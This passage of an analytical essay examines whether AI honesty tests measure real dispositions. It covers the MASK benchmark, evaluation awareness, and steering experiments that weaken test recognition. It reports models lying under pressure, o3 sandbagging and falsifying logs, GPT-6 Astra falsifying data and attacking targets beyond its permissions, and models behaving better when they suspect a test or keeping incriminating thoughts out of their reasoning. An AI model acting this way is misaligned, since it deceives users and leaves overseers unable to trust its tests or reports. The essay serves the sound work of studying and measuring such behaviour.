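| Mimicked honesty | The model writes that the heater is safe. A filter compares the reply with the shop's repair records and replaces it with a warning. | Running model or weights | False pass |

A failure is false here if the bearer was honest when the test began, and a pass is false if the bearer wasn't. False passes are likely to go uncorrected for longer than false failures, because developers usually investigate failures.

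How we describe the same events depends on whether we are asking about the honesty of the running model, the weights or the product. The story about the salesman finks the running model's honesty but leaves the weights unchanged. If the weights are honest, meaning that they produce honest running models in most suitable contexts, the story masks their honesty. The legal wording gives the running model a disposition it lacked, but if the weights lack honesty, the wording only mimics honesty in them. The two filters are part of the product, so neither test is misleading about the product, which should fail if it tells customers that a dangerous heater is safe.

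Some common explanations of a lie do not belong in the table. If the shop instructs the model to hide the fault and it does, the model has failed the test. The instruction has not masked its honesty, any more than a bribe masks a man's. The salesman's story is a better candidate for interference because it confuses the model about whose answer the tester wants. The two cases aren't sharply distinct, and a developer who wants to excuse a model will be tempted to call every instruction to lie role-play.

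A model's honesty can be mimicked even without a filter. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its good answers showed little about its ability to reason. A model might also have memorised the approved answers to a published honesty test, and repeat them even though it would lie in reply to new questions. Those answers would come from the model's own weights, and philosophers disagree about whether something inside a thing can interfere with its dispositions. The same difficulty arises for a model that answers honestly because it recognises a test.

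### Mimicked honesty or masked dishonesty?

The last row of the table can also be described as a case of masking. The model was going to lie, and the filter stopped the lie from reaching the customer. If the model has a disposition to lie, the filter masked its dishonesty. So a filter can both mimic honesty and mask dishonesty when it acts on a single reply.

Mimicking a model's honesty is different from masking its dishonesty, however. If a filter mimicked honesty, the model lacked the disposition to be honest, and the honest answer came from some other source. Without the filter, the model would not be reliably honest. It might lie, or it might say whatever resembles the text it has seen most often, regardless of what it believes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random from its vocabulary. A filter that replaced its gibberish with correct information about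 heaters would mimic honesty, but it would not mask dishonesty, because the program has none.

The claim that a filter masked a model's dishonesty is stronger. It requires that the model had a positive disposition to state what it believed false when it had a reason to, and that the causal basis of that disposition stayed in place while the filter was working. If the claim is true, the lies should appear when the filter is off, follow the model's interests, and contradict what the model says when it has nothing to gain.

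A filter can also mask dishonesty without doing much to mimic honesty. If the filter deletes the false reply and displays an error message, the customer receives neither a lie nor an honest answer. A tester who records evasions separately from honest answers, as Ren and colleagues do, would not mistake this for honesty.

The difference affects what a developer should do about the model. If the filter was masking dishonesty, the developer has something to find and remove, perhaps a goal that false answers serve. If the filter was only mimicking honesty, there may be nothing to remove, and the developer has to give the model a disposition it never had. A passed test is not evidence for one description over the other. A tester who says only that the honesty was mimicked claims less, so she is less likely to be wrong, but she also gives less warning of what will happen if the filter fails.

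### Willie's filter

A dishonest model behind a truthful filter is like Willie, the pacifist in *Finkish Dispositions* whose very big brother would hurt anyone who messed with him. Customers who ask about the heater get the truth because of the filter. An exact copy of the weights in another shop, without the filter, would tell customers that the heater was safe, and the first shop's weights are no more honest than that copy.

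Harding and Sharadin reach a similar conclusion about capabilities. They imagine a perfect filter that stops a model's output whenever the model is about to do a certain harmful thing. They say the model and the filter together lack the capability to do it, but the model still has that capability in general, and the filter masks it. They compare the filter to thick bubble wrap around a vase.

The shop's claims about its assistant may still be true. If Willie and his brother hired themselves out as a pair of bouncers, people would be right to call the pair dangerous, because the brother is part of the pair. Likewise, the filter is part of the product, so a disposition that depends on the filter can be intrinsic to the product. A customer deciding whether to believe the assistant about heaters has little reason to care which component is responsible.

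But the product may be truthful without being honest. The filter compares replies with repair records, so it detects false statements rather than lies. If the records are out of date and the model honestly reports a fault they don't mention, the filter will replace an honest answer with a false one. It will also let a reply through if the model tries to deceive a customer but says something true by accident. To enforce honesty, a filter would have to compare replies with what the model believes, which is much harder to determine than whether a heater has a fault.

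The protection also depends on the filter being present and working. Harding and Sharadin note that real filters are imperfect. Suppose a model lies in reply to 20% of the questions that give it a reason to, and a filter catches 95% of the lies. Customers then receive lies in reply to 1% of those questions. Someone who licensed the model because of that 1% figure but used it without the filter would receive twenty times as many lies.

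### Which bearer do measurements of propensity measure?

Researchers have begun to measure the tendencies of AI models with mathematical methods from psychology. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) develops a model for propensities in which too much of a tendency can be as bad as too little. Suppose a system likes red things and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red will make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the system can have a stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

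Each question therefore has a band of propensity levels, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, at which a system is likely to get it right. If θ is the system's own level, the probability of a correct answer is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The first σ is small when θ is well below the band, and the second is small when θ is well above it. The number a sets how steeply the probability falls at the edges, and A scales the result so that P is 1 in the middle of the band. For a band from −2 to 4, with the steepness Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use to illustrate their model, a system at level 1, the middle of the band, is certain to succeed. The probability is about 0.52 for a system at −2 and about 0.20 for one at −3. To estimate θ for a real system, the researchers give it about 250 easy questions and find the value that makes its pattern of right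 and wrong answers most probable.

They did this with twelve language models and four propensities. One was ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. They tested each model without a system prompt and then with seven prompts, which ranged from instructions to be extremely biased one way (−3) to extremely biased the other way (+3). Without a prompt, Llama 3.2 was strongly inclined to take risks, at −2.79 on the scale of risk aversion. With prompts, the measured level usually followed the requested level closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or higher.

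These estimates mainly describe running models. Each value of θ is for a combination of weights and system prompt, so the same weights get a different value for every prompt. Even the run without a prompt measures the weights in a particular context, an empty one, which most products don't use. How θ changes between prompts is a better guide to the weights, since only the prompts differ. The correlation captures only part of that change, because it can be high even when the level hardly moves. Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.95 for ultracrepidarianism, although its level stayed negative even when the prompts pushed it the other way.

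*EigenBench* (2025) tries to separate the effect of a model's weights on its behaviour from the effect of its prompt. It combined five models with five personas, such as "utilitarian" and "corporate", and compared the trust scores of the 25 combinations, which measure how well their behaviour fits certain values. The persona explained 79% of the variation in the scores and the underlying model 21%. This is some evidence that models have tendencies that persist when the prompt changes. The percentages depend on how much the personas differ, though, and the model's share would presumably have been larger with five very similar ones.

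None of this work measures honesty. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extend the method to 28 propensities, including Machiavellianism and conscientiousness but not honesty. They checked the new questions themselves, not any AI system. One language model wrote more than 8,000 items, each with an intended band, and another model judged the band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the items and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%. Romero and colleagues recommend locating a system on these scales by shifting it with system prompts. They leave the stability of propensities over a conversation to future research, but that stability matters a great deal if a message can fink a running model.

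The method could probably accommodate honesty. Answering truthfully would require only a little honesty when a question offers a small reward for lying, and more when the reward is large. The band for each question would have no upper limit, which the mathematics allows. But using system prompts to shift the model creates a problem for honesty that it doesn't create for risk aversion. An instruction to be extremely dishonest is itself a reason to answer falsely, and so part of the stimulus. If the weights are honest, they should produce running models that resist the instruction. If a model followed every prompt perfectly, from scrupulous honesty to constant lying, its level of honesty under each prompt would be well measured, but its weights would not be honest.

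In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) take an approach that suits the weights better. They varied twelve features of a situation, across 23 models and 11 test environments, to see how these affect a model's tendency towards unsanctioned behaviour. Six features were strategic, meaning roughly that they bear on what the model would gain by misbehaving, and six were not. The two groups contributed about equally to explaining the models' behaviour. Unsanctioned behaviour is not the same as lying, but if honesty followed this pattern, a good deal of the variation in a model's answers would come from features that gave it no reason to lie. Those features would not be part of the stimulus for honesty, and a tester would have to consider whether they were masking honesty or mimicking it.

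## Do test conditions change how honestly models answer?

Test conditions can make a model answer more or less honestly. A prompt that gives the model a reason to lie should lower the honesty a tester observes, while signs of a test may raise it. For lying in particular, the evidence for the first effect is much better than the evidence for the second.

### How MASK detects a lie

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing how often language models lie when a prompt gives them a reason to. The name stands for "Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge" and is unrelated to the philosophers' masks.

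Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A human writer wrote a pressure prompt for each, describing a realistic situation where telling the truth conflicts with another aim. In some prompts, the model's instructions privately give it facts and encourage it to tell the user something different, much as in the heater shop. Others ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, to produce false statistics or disinformation, or to stand by an earlier false statement. The rest involve well-known facts that the situation makes inconvenient.

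Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard page uses the example of whether there are living woolly mammoths in the San Diego Zoo. Suppose the pressure prompt asks the model to write an advertisement for mammoth tours. The tester records the response, then asks the model three times, in separate conversations without pressure, whether the zoo has living mammoths. If the three answers differ, she concludes that the model has no stable belief. If they agree, she asks two related questions and credits the model with a belief only if those answers are also consistent.

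Another language model reads the advertisement and the neutral answers and works out what each implies about the proposition. A program compares the two, counting a contradiction as a lie and agreement as honesty. A non-committal reply, such as "some people say there are mammoths", counts as an evasion. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them.

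The benchmark's main score is the percentage of examples on which the model did not lie. Evasions and cases where the model has no stable belief therefore improve the score. The table shows how much this matters. I calculated the third and fifth columns from the percentages that Ren and colleagues report.

| Model | Honest | Evasion or no belief | Lie | Honesty score | At least one lie in ten runs |
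|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 25.8% | 26.6% | 73.4 | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 33.7% | 44.5% | 55.5 | 63.0% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 22.8% | 63.0% | 37.0 | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 73.0% | 13.1% | 86.9 | 35.8% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best score in the table but the fewest honest answers. It mostly evaded the question or had no stable belief to contradict. Evasion doesn't lower the score, so a program that replied "no comment" to everything would score 100.

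### How often the models lied

Ren and colleagues say they tested 30 models, although their full results list 32. The share of lies ranged from 13.1% for Llama 3.2 1B to 63.0% for Grok 2, and every model was explicitly honest on fewer than half of the examples. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but lied more often, partly because small models often have no stable belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left those cases out, the link between computing power and lying weakened.

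They also ran each pressure prompt ten times on most of the models and counted the examples that produced at least one lie. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share rose from 26.6% with one run to 42.1% with ten. If it had a 26.6% chance of lying on every run of every example, it would have lied at least once on about 95% of the examples. Its lies were therefore concentrated on particular examples, which makes it more like the model that always lies on certain questions than the one that occasionally lies on any of them, though it clearly does some of both.

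These percentages don't measure how often the models lie in ordinary use, because the benchmark's makers selected prompts for their ability to elicit deception. According to Scale Labs, the writers developed the prompts against seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept a prompt unchanged only if a model responded to it deceptively. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but the resulting mix of prompts is very different from everyday conversation. This selection may also favour newer models, since nobody designed the prompts to defeat them.

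Telling the models to be honest helped somewhat. Before the pressure prompt, Ren and colleagues added a developer's message asking the model to respond "in a way that is honest and truthful". This raised the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and by 8.8% for Llama-2-13B. The weights were the same with and without the message, so some of the lies depended on the context. But both models were small and already old when tested, so the result may not hold for current models.

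Scores on the public ranking have risen a lot since then. In October 2026 the highest was 96.28, and Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, shared first place with a score of 95.33 when it used extended reasoning before answering. Other models score below 50. The ranking uses 500 private examples, so developers can't train on the exact questions, though they can train on similar ones.

A model can score high and still evade often. Scale Labs puts evasions and missing beliefs at roughly 25–35% of responses across models. If that range holds for the top-ranked models, one that scores 96 is explicitly honest on 61–71% of examples.

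The ranking also suggests that letting a model reason before answering can affect its score, though not always in the same direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82.13 with extended reasoning and 72.27 without it. OpenAI's o3-mini scores 49.73 at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.80 at its highest, a difference that could be chance.

### Does pressure reveal a disposition to lie?

On the natural reading, MASK reveals a disposition. A test of honesty has to give the model a reason to answer falsely, and a pressure prompt does this, so a model that lies in response fails the test.

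There is some evidence that the lies reflect more than the wording of the prompts. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between many outcomes, including honest acts such as returning a lost wallet and dishonest ones such as falsifying a financial report. They used the choices to estimate how much each model values honesty. Models that valued it more tended to lie less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.5 on the broader of two measures. We would expect this if something fairly stable in the weights contributed to both results, although a correlation across models doesn't show what it was.

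Alternatively, the pressure prompt may mask an honest disposition by drawing the model into role-play, as the salesman's story did with the heater assistant. Ren and colleagues tried to rule this out by rejecting obvious fiction, silly claims and settings without consequences. They also avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company", which might make a prompt look like a test.

But they did not check whether a model intended to mislead anyone. They inferred intent from the situation, as when a false press statement would plausibly deceive its readers. A model might treat some of these requests as drafting exercises, in which case its false sentences would not be lies by their definition. This is most likely to be a problem for prompts that openly ask the model to contradict what it believes. Scale Labs reports that these make up 15–25% of the prompts in most categories and about half in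 the disinformation category. Even there, "it was only drafting" is a weak excuse for writing convincing disinformation for publication, since an honest person can refuse to write it.

### Could the pressure change the belief?

The prompt may also change what the model believes. MASK takes the model's belief from neutral conversations and its statement from a pressured one, so it compares two running models that share the same weights. If the pressure prompt had persuaded the second running model that the zoo had mammoths, its advertisement would be a mistake, like that of the clerk with the out-of-date timetable, but MASK would count it as a lie.

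The benchmark has several defences against this. Its makers excluded prompts that claim "new evidence" for the false answer or present a well-researched case for it. They also chose facts that anyone can verify and that, where possible, come from the period covered by the models' training. In the 27% of private examples where the instructions supply the facts, the model has read the truth in the same conversation just before it makes its statement.

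Asking the neutral question three times shows that the belief is stable across neutral conversations, but the worry is about what happens in a conversation that isn't neutral.

In the most relevant check, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure after GPT-4o had answered the pressure prompts and asked it, in the same conversations, whether its previous answer had been true. Excluding evasions, its replies agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6% of cases. A model that had come to believe its answer under pressure should have said that the answer was true, so an admission that it was false is evidence that the model had kept its earlier belief. This evidence is not conclusive, because the follow-up question also changes the running model and might have restored a belief that the pressure had displaced. They also report the check for only one model.

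Whether a prompt is likely to change a model's belief depends on the fact. An instruction to sell tours is unlikely to persuade a large model that mammoths are alive. A prompt could more easily shift a model's estimate of an obscure statistic, especially if the prompt includes figures. For most of the well-known facts in MASK, a lie is therefore a better explanation for a false answer than a changed belief, and the remaining doubt is mainly about whether the model is role-playing.

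### Can models tell a test from real use?

Most research on conditions that might raise observed honesty concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues state in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that safety tests are generally recognisable as tests. A model that recognised one could answer more carefully than it would with a customer.

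A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, yet not notice that it is taking one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured only whether models could recognise tests when asked. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, which researchers call deployment. They showed each transcript to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation aimed to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

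They then calculated the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separated the two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. An earlier study, from 2025, used different transcripts and found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model used tools.

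Models can often tell when they are being tested, but their answers depend on how they are asked. When GPT-5.4 was asked about the motive behind a set of programming tests and a set of office tasks, it almost never answered that it was to measure performance. Yet it usually said the same transcripts came from a test when asked about their origin. Both answers may be right, because a test can consist of realistic work, but the difference makes "the model knew it was a test" a less definite claim than it sounds.

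Models also respond to clues that have little to do with testing. Li and colleagues found that every model scored transcripts of real use as less test-like when a Claude model had written the replies. Which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, though ideally it would account for none.

This method assumes that the model answers honestly when asked whether a transcript is a test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested this assumption. A model that hid its awareness would seem unaware. To rule this out, the tester would already need to know that the model was honest.

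### Awareness that models don't state

Researchers can also look for remarks about being tested in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This shows awareness during the task, but only when the model mentions it. *EvalDetectBench* cites Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, as finding that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests in under 1% of cases.

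*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares what models state about being tested with what their internal activity shows. The researchers collected 3,000 answers from each of six models, and more than 93.9% of the answers did not state any awareness of being tested. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones. This worked for every model, and to some extent even before the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

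*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also used probes and concluded that models may readily identify current deception tests as artificial, which is a reason to worry about honesty tests in particular. But a probe can succeed because test prompts are tidier or more formal than real ones. Its success shows that the model's internal activity carries information about the difference, but doesn't show that the model uses that information to decide how honestly to answer.

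*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards whether it recognised a test does not reveal whether it did so while responding to the original prompt. The question itself may have made the model consider the possibility.

It may be impossible to keep models from recognizing some tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between awareness that comes from the test environment and awareness that comes from the task. Testers can make fake files and tools more convincing. But if nobody yet trusts a model to do the task, a well-informed model has reason to suspect a test however good the files are.

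### What changed while o3 was training

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of covert misconduct in AI models, including OpenAI's o3. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked more closely at how o3's awareness of tests had developed.

One stage of o3's training, before any safety training, rewarded it for solving difficult tasks. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Over this stage, the share of these tests in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability. The training in this stage included no alignment tests, so practice on them does not explain the rise.

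In one test, o3 fills in a private survey that will determine what powers it receives later, then has to give a copy to a safety board. The board will refuse to grant them if the answers seem too power-seeking, so o3 has a reason to lie by falsifying the copy. During this stage of training, o3 reasoned more and more about who might be checking, but its rate of misconduct fluctuated with no significant net change.

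Later training produced a more confusing pattern. Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured metagaming, which means reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised when that lies outside the story the task tells. It includes awareness of alignment tests but is broader. They compared the model at the end of the first stage with the o3 that OpenAI released:

| Test | Misconduct | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misconduct |
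|---|---|---|---|
| Log falsification | Writing false records to avoid a penalty, a form of lying | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Sandbagging | Deliberately doing badly on questions, which is deceptive but need not involve a false statement of belief | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In both tests, metagaming and misconduct moved in the same direction. If thinking about supervision simply made o3 behave well, we would expect them to move in opposite directions. But training also changed many other things about the model, so these figures don't show that metagaming causes misconduct either. In the sandbagging test, o3 learns that a high score would stop its release, so thinking about the consequences of the test may itself give it a motive to cheat.

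Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the fall in the log test may mean that o3 learned to keep honest records for good reasons, or that it learned not to write down its thoughts about grading, but they could not yet tell which. They also report that the original study found a causal effect of o3's test awareness on its misconduct. This is stronger evidence than any of these correlations, and it depends on experiments that change what the model recognises.

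### The strongest models of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published its own tests of the model, two of which concern honesty fairly directly. One counts false reports during programming tasks, such as a claim to have checked something the model never checked. The other gives the model a task that needs a web search, removes the search tool, and counts how often the model fails to say so in its final answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made false reports four times as often as Astra and failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often.

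OpenAI ran these tests without the instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour. The results are therefore better evidence about the weights than about the products. They are also somewhat ambiguous as evidence of lying, because a false report can be a careless mistake and not mentioning a broken tool is an omission.

Astra's good results are harder to interpret because it sometimes showed awareness of being tested. To make a test look like real work, OpenAI took 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, cut each conversation short, and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn. A monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

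This stated awareness probably doesn't explain the improvement. If misconduct would otherwise have been equally common in all the tasks, perfect behaviour in the 9.6% where Astra mentioned a test would have reduced its flags by only about a tenth, but they fell by more than half. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Most of the serious examples OpenAI describes involve unauthorised actions, such as using a secret access key, so this is mainly evidence about overstepping permissions and only slightly about lying.

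Unstated awareness of being tested could still explain the difference. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. Finding no mention of a test in Astra's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that it was unaware of one. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra could be faking good behaviour and that OpenAI's tests do not rule this out. The post is right about the tests, but that is a reason to withhold judgment and doesn't by itself make faking likely.

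Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra for strategic deception. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a human, which is lying in the ordinary sense. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified no labels in a further 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected cases at its earlier rate. The explanation seems to have made a difference, but it gave Astra an extra reason to be accurate and did not obviously make the test easier to recognise.

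In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the first of these settings. Apollo concluded that, with Astra so often aware of being tested and only three days of testing, low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about Astra either way. This seems right, because high awareness and low rates of lying could occur together without awareness causing the honesty. Better-trained models might both notice tests more often and lie less.

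Anthropic's reports on some of its 2026 models also describe improved honesty alongside signs that the models recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.8 is markedly more honest in tasks where it acts on its own, including being less likely to leave flawed code unreported, but also reports "concerning hints" about evaluation awareness. It says Claude Sonnet 5 is less prone to telling users what they want to hear, but states that it is being tested significantly more than earlier models did. The direction of the trend can depend on the measure. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that stated awareness was higher in that model than in its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite.

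Making tests more realistic doesn't always reveal worse behaviour. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated tester real system prompts, tools and code. Their measure of how well tests pass for real use rose from an average of 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) did not change significantly. Reward hacking is a kind of cheating, and lying might respond differently to more realistic tests.

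A model that suspects a test may even behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises that seemed, by accident, to have internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, and its methods included inventing identities to deceive software developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. These results mainly concern unauthorised attacks, though inventing identities is also deceptive.

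In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. The institute does not yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would behave outside a test. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what their instructions allowed.

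## Which experiments could separate an honest model from one that only looks honest when tested?

If GPT-6 Astra behaves well partly because it notices tests, it should behave worse when it doesn't notice them. A good way to check is to keep the weights, the question and the reason to lie the same, and remove only the cues that it is in a test. This is like taking the packing out of a packed cup and hitting the cup again, with nothing else changed. Comparing the tests the model noticed with the ones it missed is a poor way to check, because they may differ in other ways. For example, a clumsy test may be easy to spot and also give the model little reason to lie.

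Testers can try to tell the two apart by altering the model's internal activity or by writing a test that doesn't look like one. Either way, they will find it hard to be sure that nothing else has changed.

### What an inspection would find

If a model lies once the tester has removed the signs of a test, then recognising the test had either masked the running model's disposition to lie, leaving it in place, or acted as a fink and removed it. The two cases differ in the model's internal state during the original test, as with the packed cup and the sorcerer's glass.

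A mask leaves the cause of the lie in place while the model answers honestly. The heater assistant might still aim to make the sale, and hold back a false reply only because someone is checking. A tester who could read its internal activity during the test might find that goal. Researchers can already do something similar for misconduct that does occur. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware at the time that they are transgressive.

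With a fink, the basis for lying is gone by the time the model answers, as when the mention of safety law turned the heater assistant into a careful adviser. A tester who inspected the model during the test would find no interest in selling, so she would have to inspect it before any sign of a test appeared, or in a conversation without one. If she cares about the weights, she doesn't have this problem, because a prompt cannot change them.

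She might also learn something by letting the model read the whole test normally and weakening its recognition of the test only as it starts to answer. If recognition was just stopping the model from lying, it should now lie. If recognition had already removed the basis for lying, the answer should stay honest. This isn't conclusive, because what the model stored while reading could still carry the information that it is in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes altering a model's activity either throughout the prompt or only at the latest token, so the technique exists. In the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described below, Anthropic altered every token, so the results cannot distinguish a fink from a mask.

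### Weakening a model's recognition of tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 artificial scenarios in which it could gain something by misbehaving, for example by deleting evidence against itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model stated that it was in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved.

The researchers then looked for parts of the model's internal activity that might represent being in a test. A layer's activity at each token is a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space, and some concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. The researchers found four directions by taking pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracting the model's activity on one from its activity on the other. Another ten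 came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into separate features that people can label. One of these had the label "Fake or suspicious content".

To weaken a direction v, the researchers subtracted a multiple of it from the activity h at every token:

h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. If it is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. Anthropic chose the strengths by trial and error and excluded garbled answers.

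Weakening any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and weakening some of them also made it misbehave. The table gives the results for three sets of scenarios.

| Scenarios | States that it is in a test, normally | Misconduct, normally | Highest misconduct with a direction weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for self-interested misconduct (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
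| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers changed the model's activity by the same amount along ten randomly chosen autoencoder features. In the first set of scenarios, this reduced mentions of tests less than the targeted changes did and produced no misconduct, so a disturbance of that size was not enough by itself to cause it. But the control matched the size of only the autoencoder changes. The directions from pairs of prompts varied in length, so changes along some of them may have been larger.

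Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. Recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because even the worst result in the first set was below the older Claude Sonnet 4's result of about 11%. The effect also varied with the kind of scenario. In the financial tests the model seldom mentioned being tested, so there may have been little recognition to remove.

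The researchers counted misconduct rather than lies, although some of the scenarios invited the model to falsify records. In the first set, they always took the model's most probable next token, which can hide occasional misconduct.

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) had already found that altering test awareness in this way could affect whether models complied with harmful requests. In February 2026 Anthropic repeated its own experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, whose *System Card* (2026) lists deception and sycophancy among the behaviours tested. The overall result, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was a modest rise in certain kinds of misconduct, particularly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, "with limited effects on other evaluations". Those other evaluations seem to include the tests of deception,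 and if they do, weakening the model's recognition of tests did not make it much more deceptive.

This is mildly reassuring, but thezvi reports that the intervention reduced Opus 4.6's stated awareness of being tested and had little effect on its unstated awareness. If the model could still recognise tests, we would expect little change in its behaviour whether or not it was honest. Anthropic also suggests that the model may spot misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested, and that it would do this with real users too. If so, the intervention weakened one of the model's ordinary defences as well as its recognition of tests.

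It is also hard to know whether researchers have found the right direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared, prompt by prompt, how strongly each model's activity pointed towards "test" with how clearly its answer mentioned a test. The correlation did not exceed 0.19 in any of the six models, and in four of them a random direction did at least as well. Yet pushing the activity towards "test" made models mention tests more. So pushing along a direction can change what a model says about tests even if the direction explains little of what the model says without the push.

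### An example with invented figures

Here is how such an experiment on lying might turn out. The figures are invented. A tester asks a model 1,000 questions, each of which gives it a reason to lie, under three conditions:

| Condition | Lies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 2% |
| Recognition of tests weakened | 12% |
| Random change of equal size | 3% |

The random change shows roughly how much lying the disturbance alone would cause. The 9-percentage-point difference between 12% and 3% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points if we treat the answers as independent. The difference between 3% and 2% is within its margin of error, so the random change may have had no effect. The tester should try several random directions in case this one was unusually harmless. If twenty of them all gave rates between 2% and 4%, she could be fairly confident that the 12% came from something specific to the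 direction she weakened.

She must also check that the extra false answers are lies rather than mistakes, since the change might have damaged the model's memory for facts. With the same change in place, she can ask the sort of neutral question that MASK uses in a separate conversation. If the model still gives the right answer when it has no reason to lie, damaged memory is a poor explanation for the false answers.

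If the results pass these checks, they support the claim that the model lies less on these questions because it recognises the test. The ordinary score of 2% would then underestimate how often the model would lie on the same questions if it didn't recognise a test. But 12% isn't an estimate of how often it lies to customers, because few of their questions give it a reason to lie. It may also be the wrong rate for these questions, since the change may have removed only part of the recognition or damaged something else as well.

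She also couldn't infer the model's motive from the figures. Anthropic points out that noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so its own results could arise without a scheming model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

### Could the intervention create the lies?

A defender of the model can accept all these figures and say that the model was honest until the tester interfered with it. On this view, the intervention is like the electro-fink, which makes a dead wire live. The tester has found a disposition to lie, but it belongs to an altered running model that no customer will use. The intervention doesn't change the weights, so it can't have given them a new disposition, but it could still mimic dishonesty by making honest weights produce lies.

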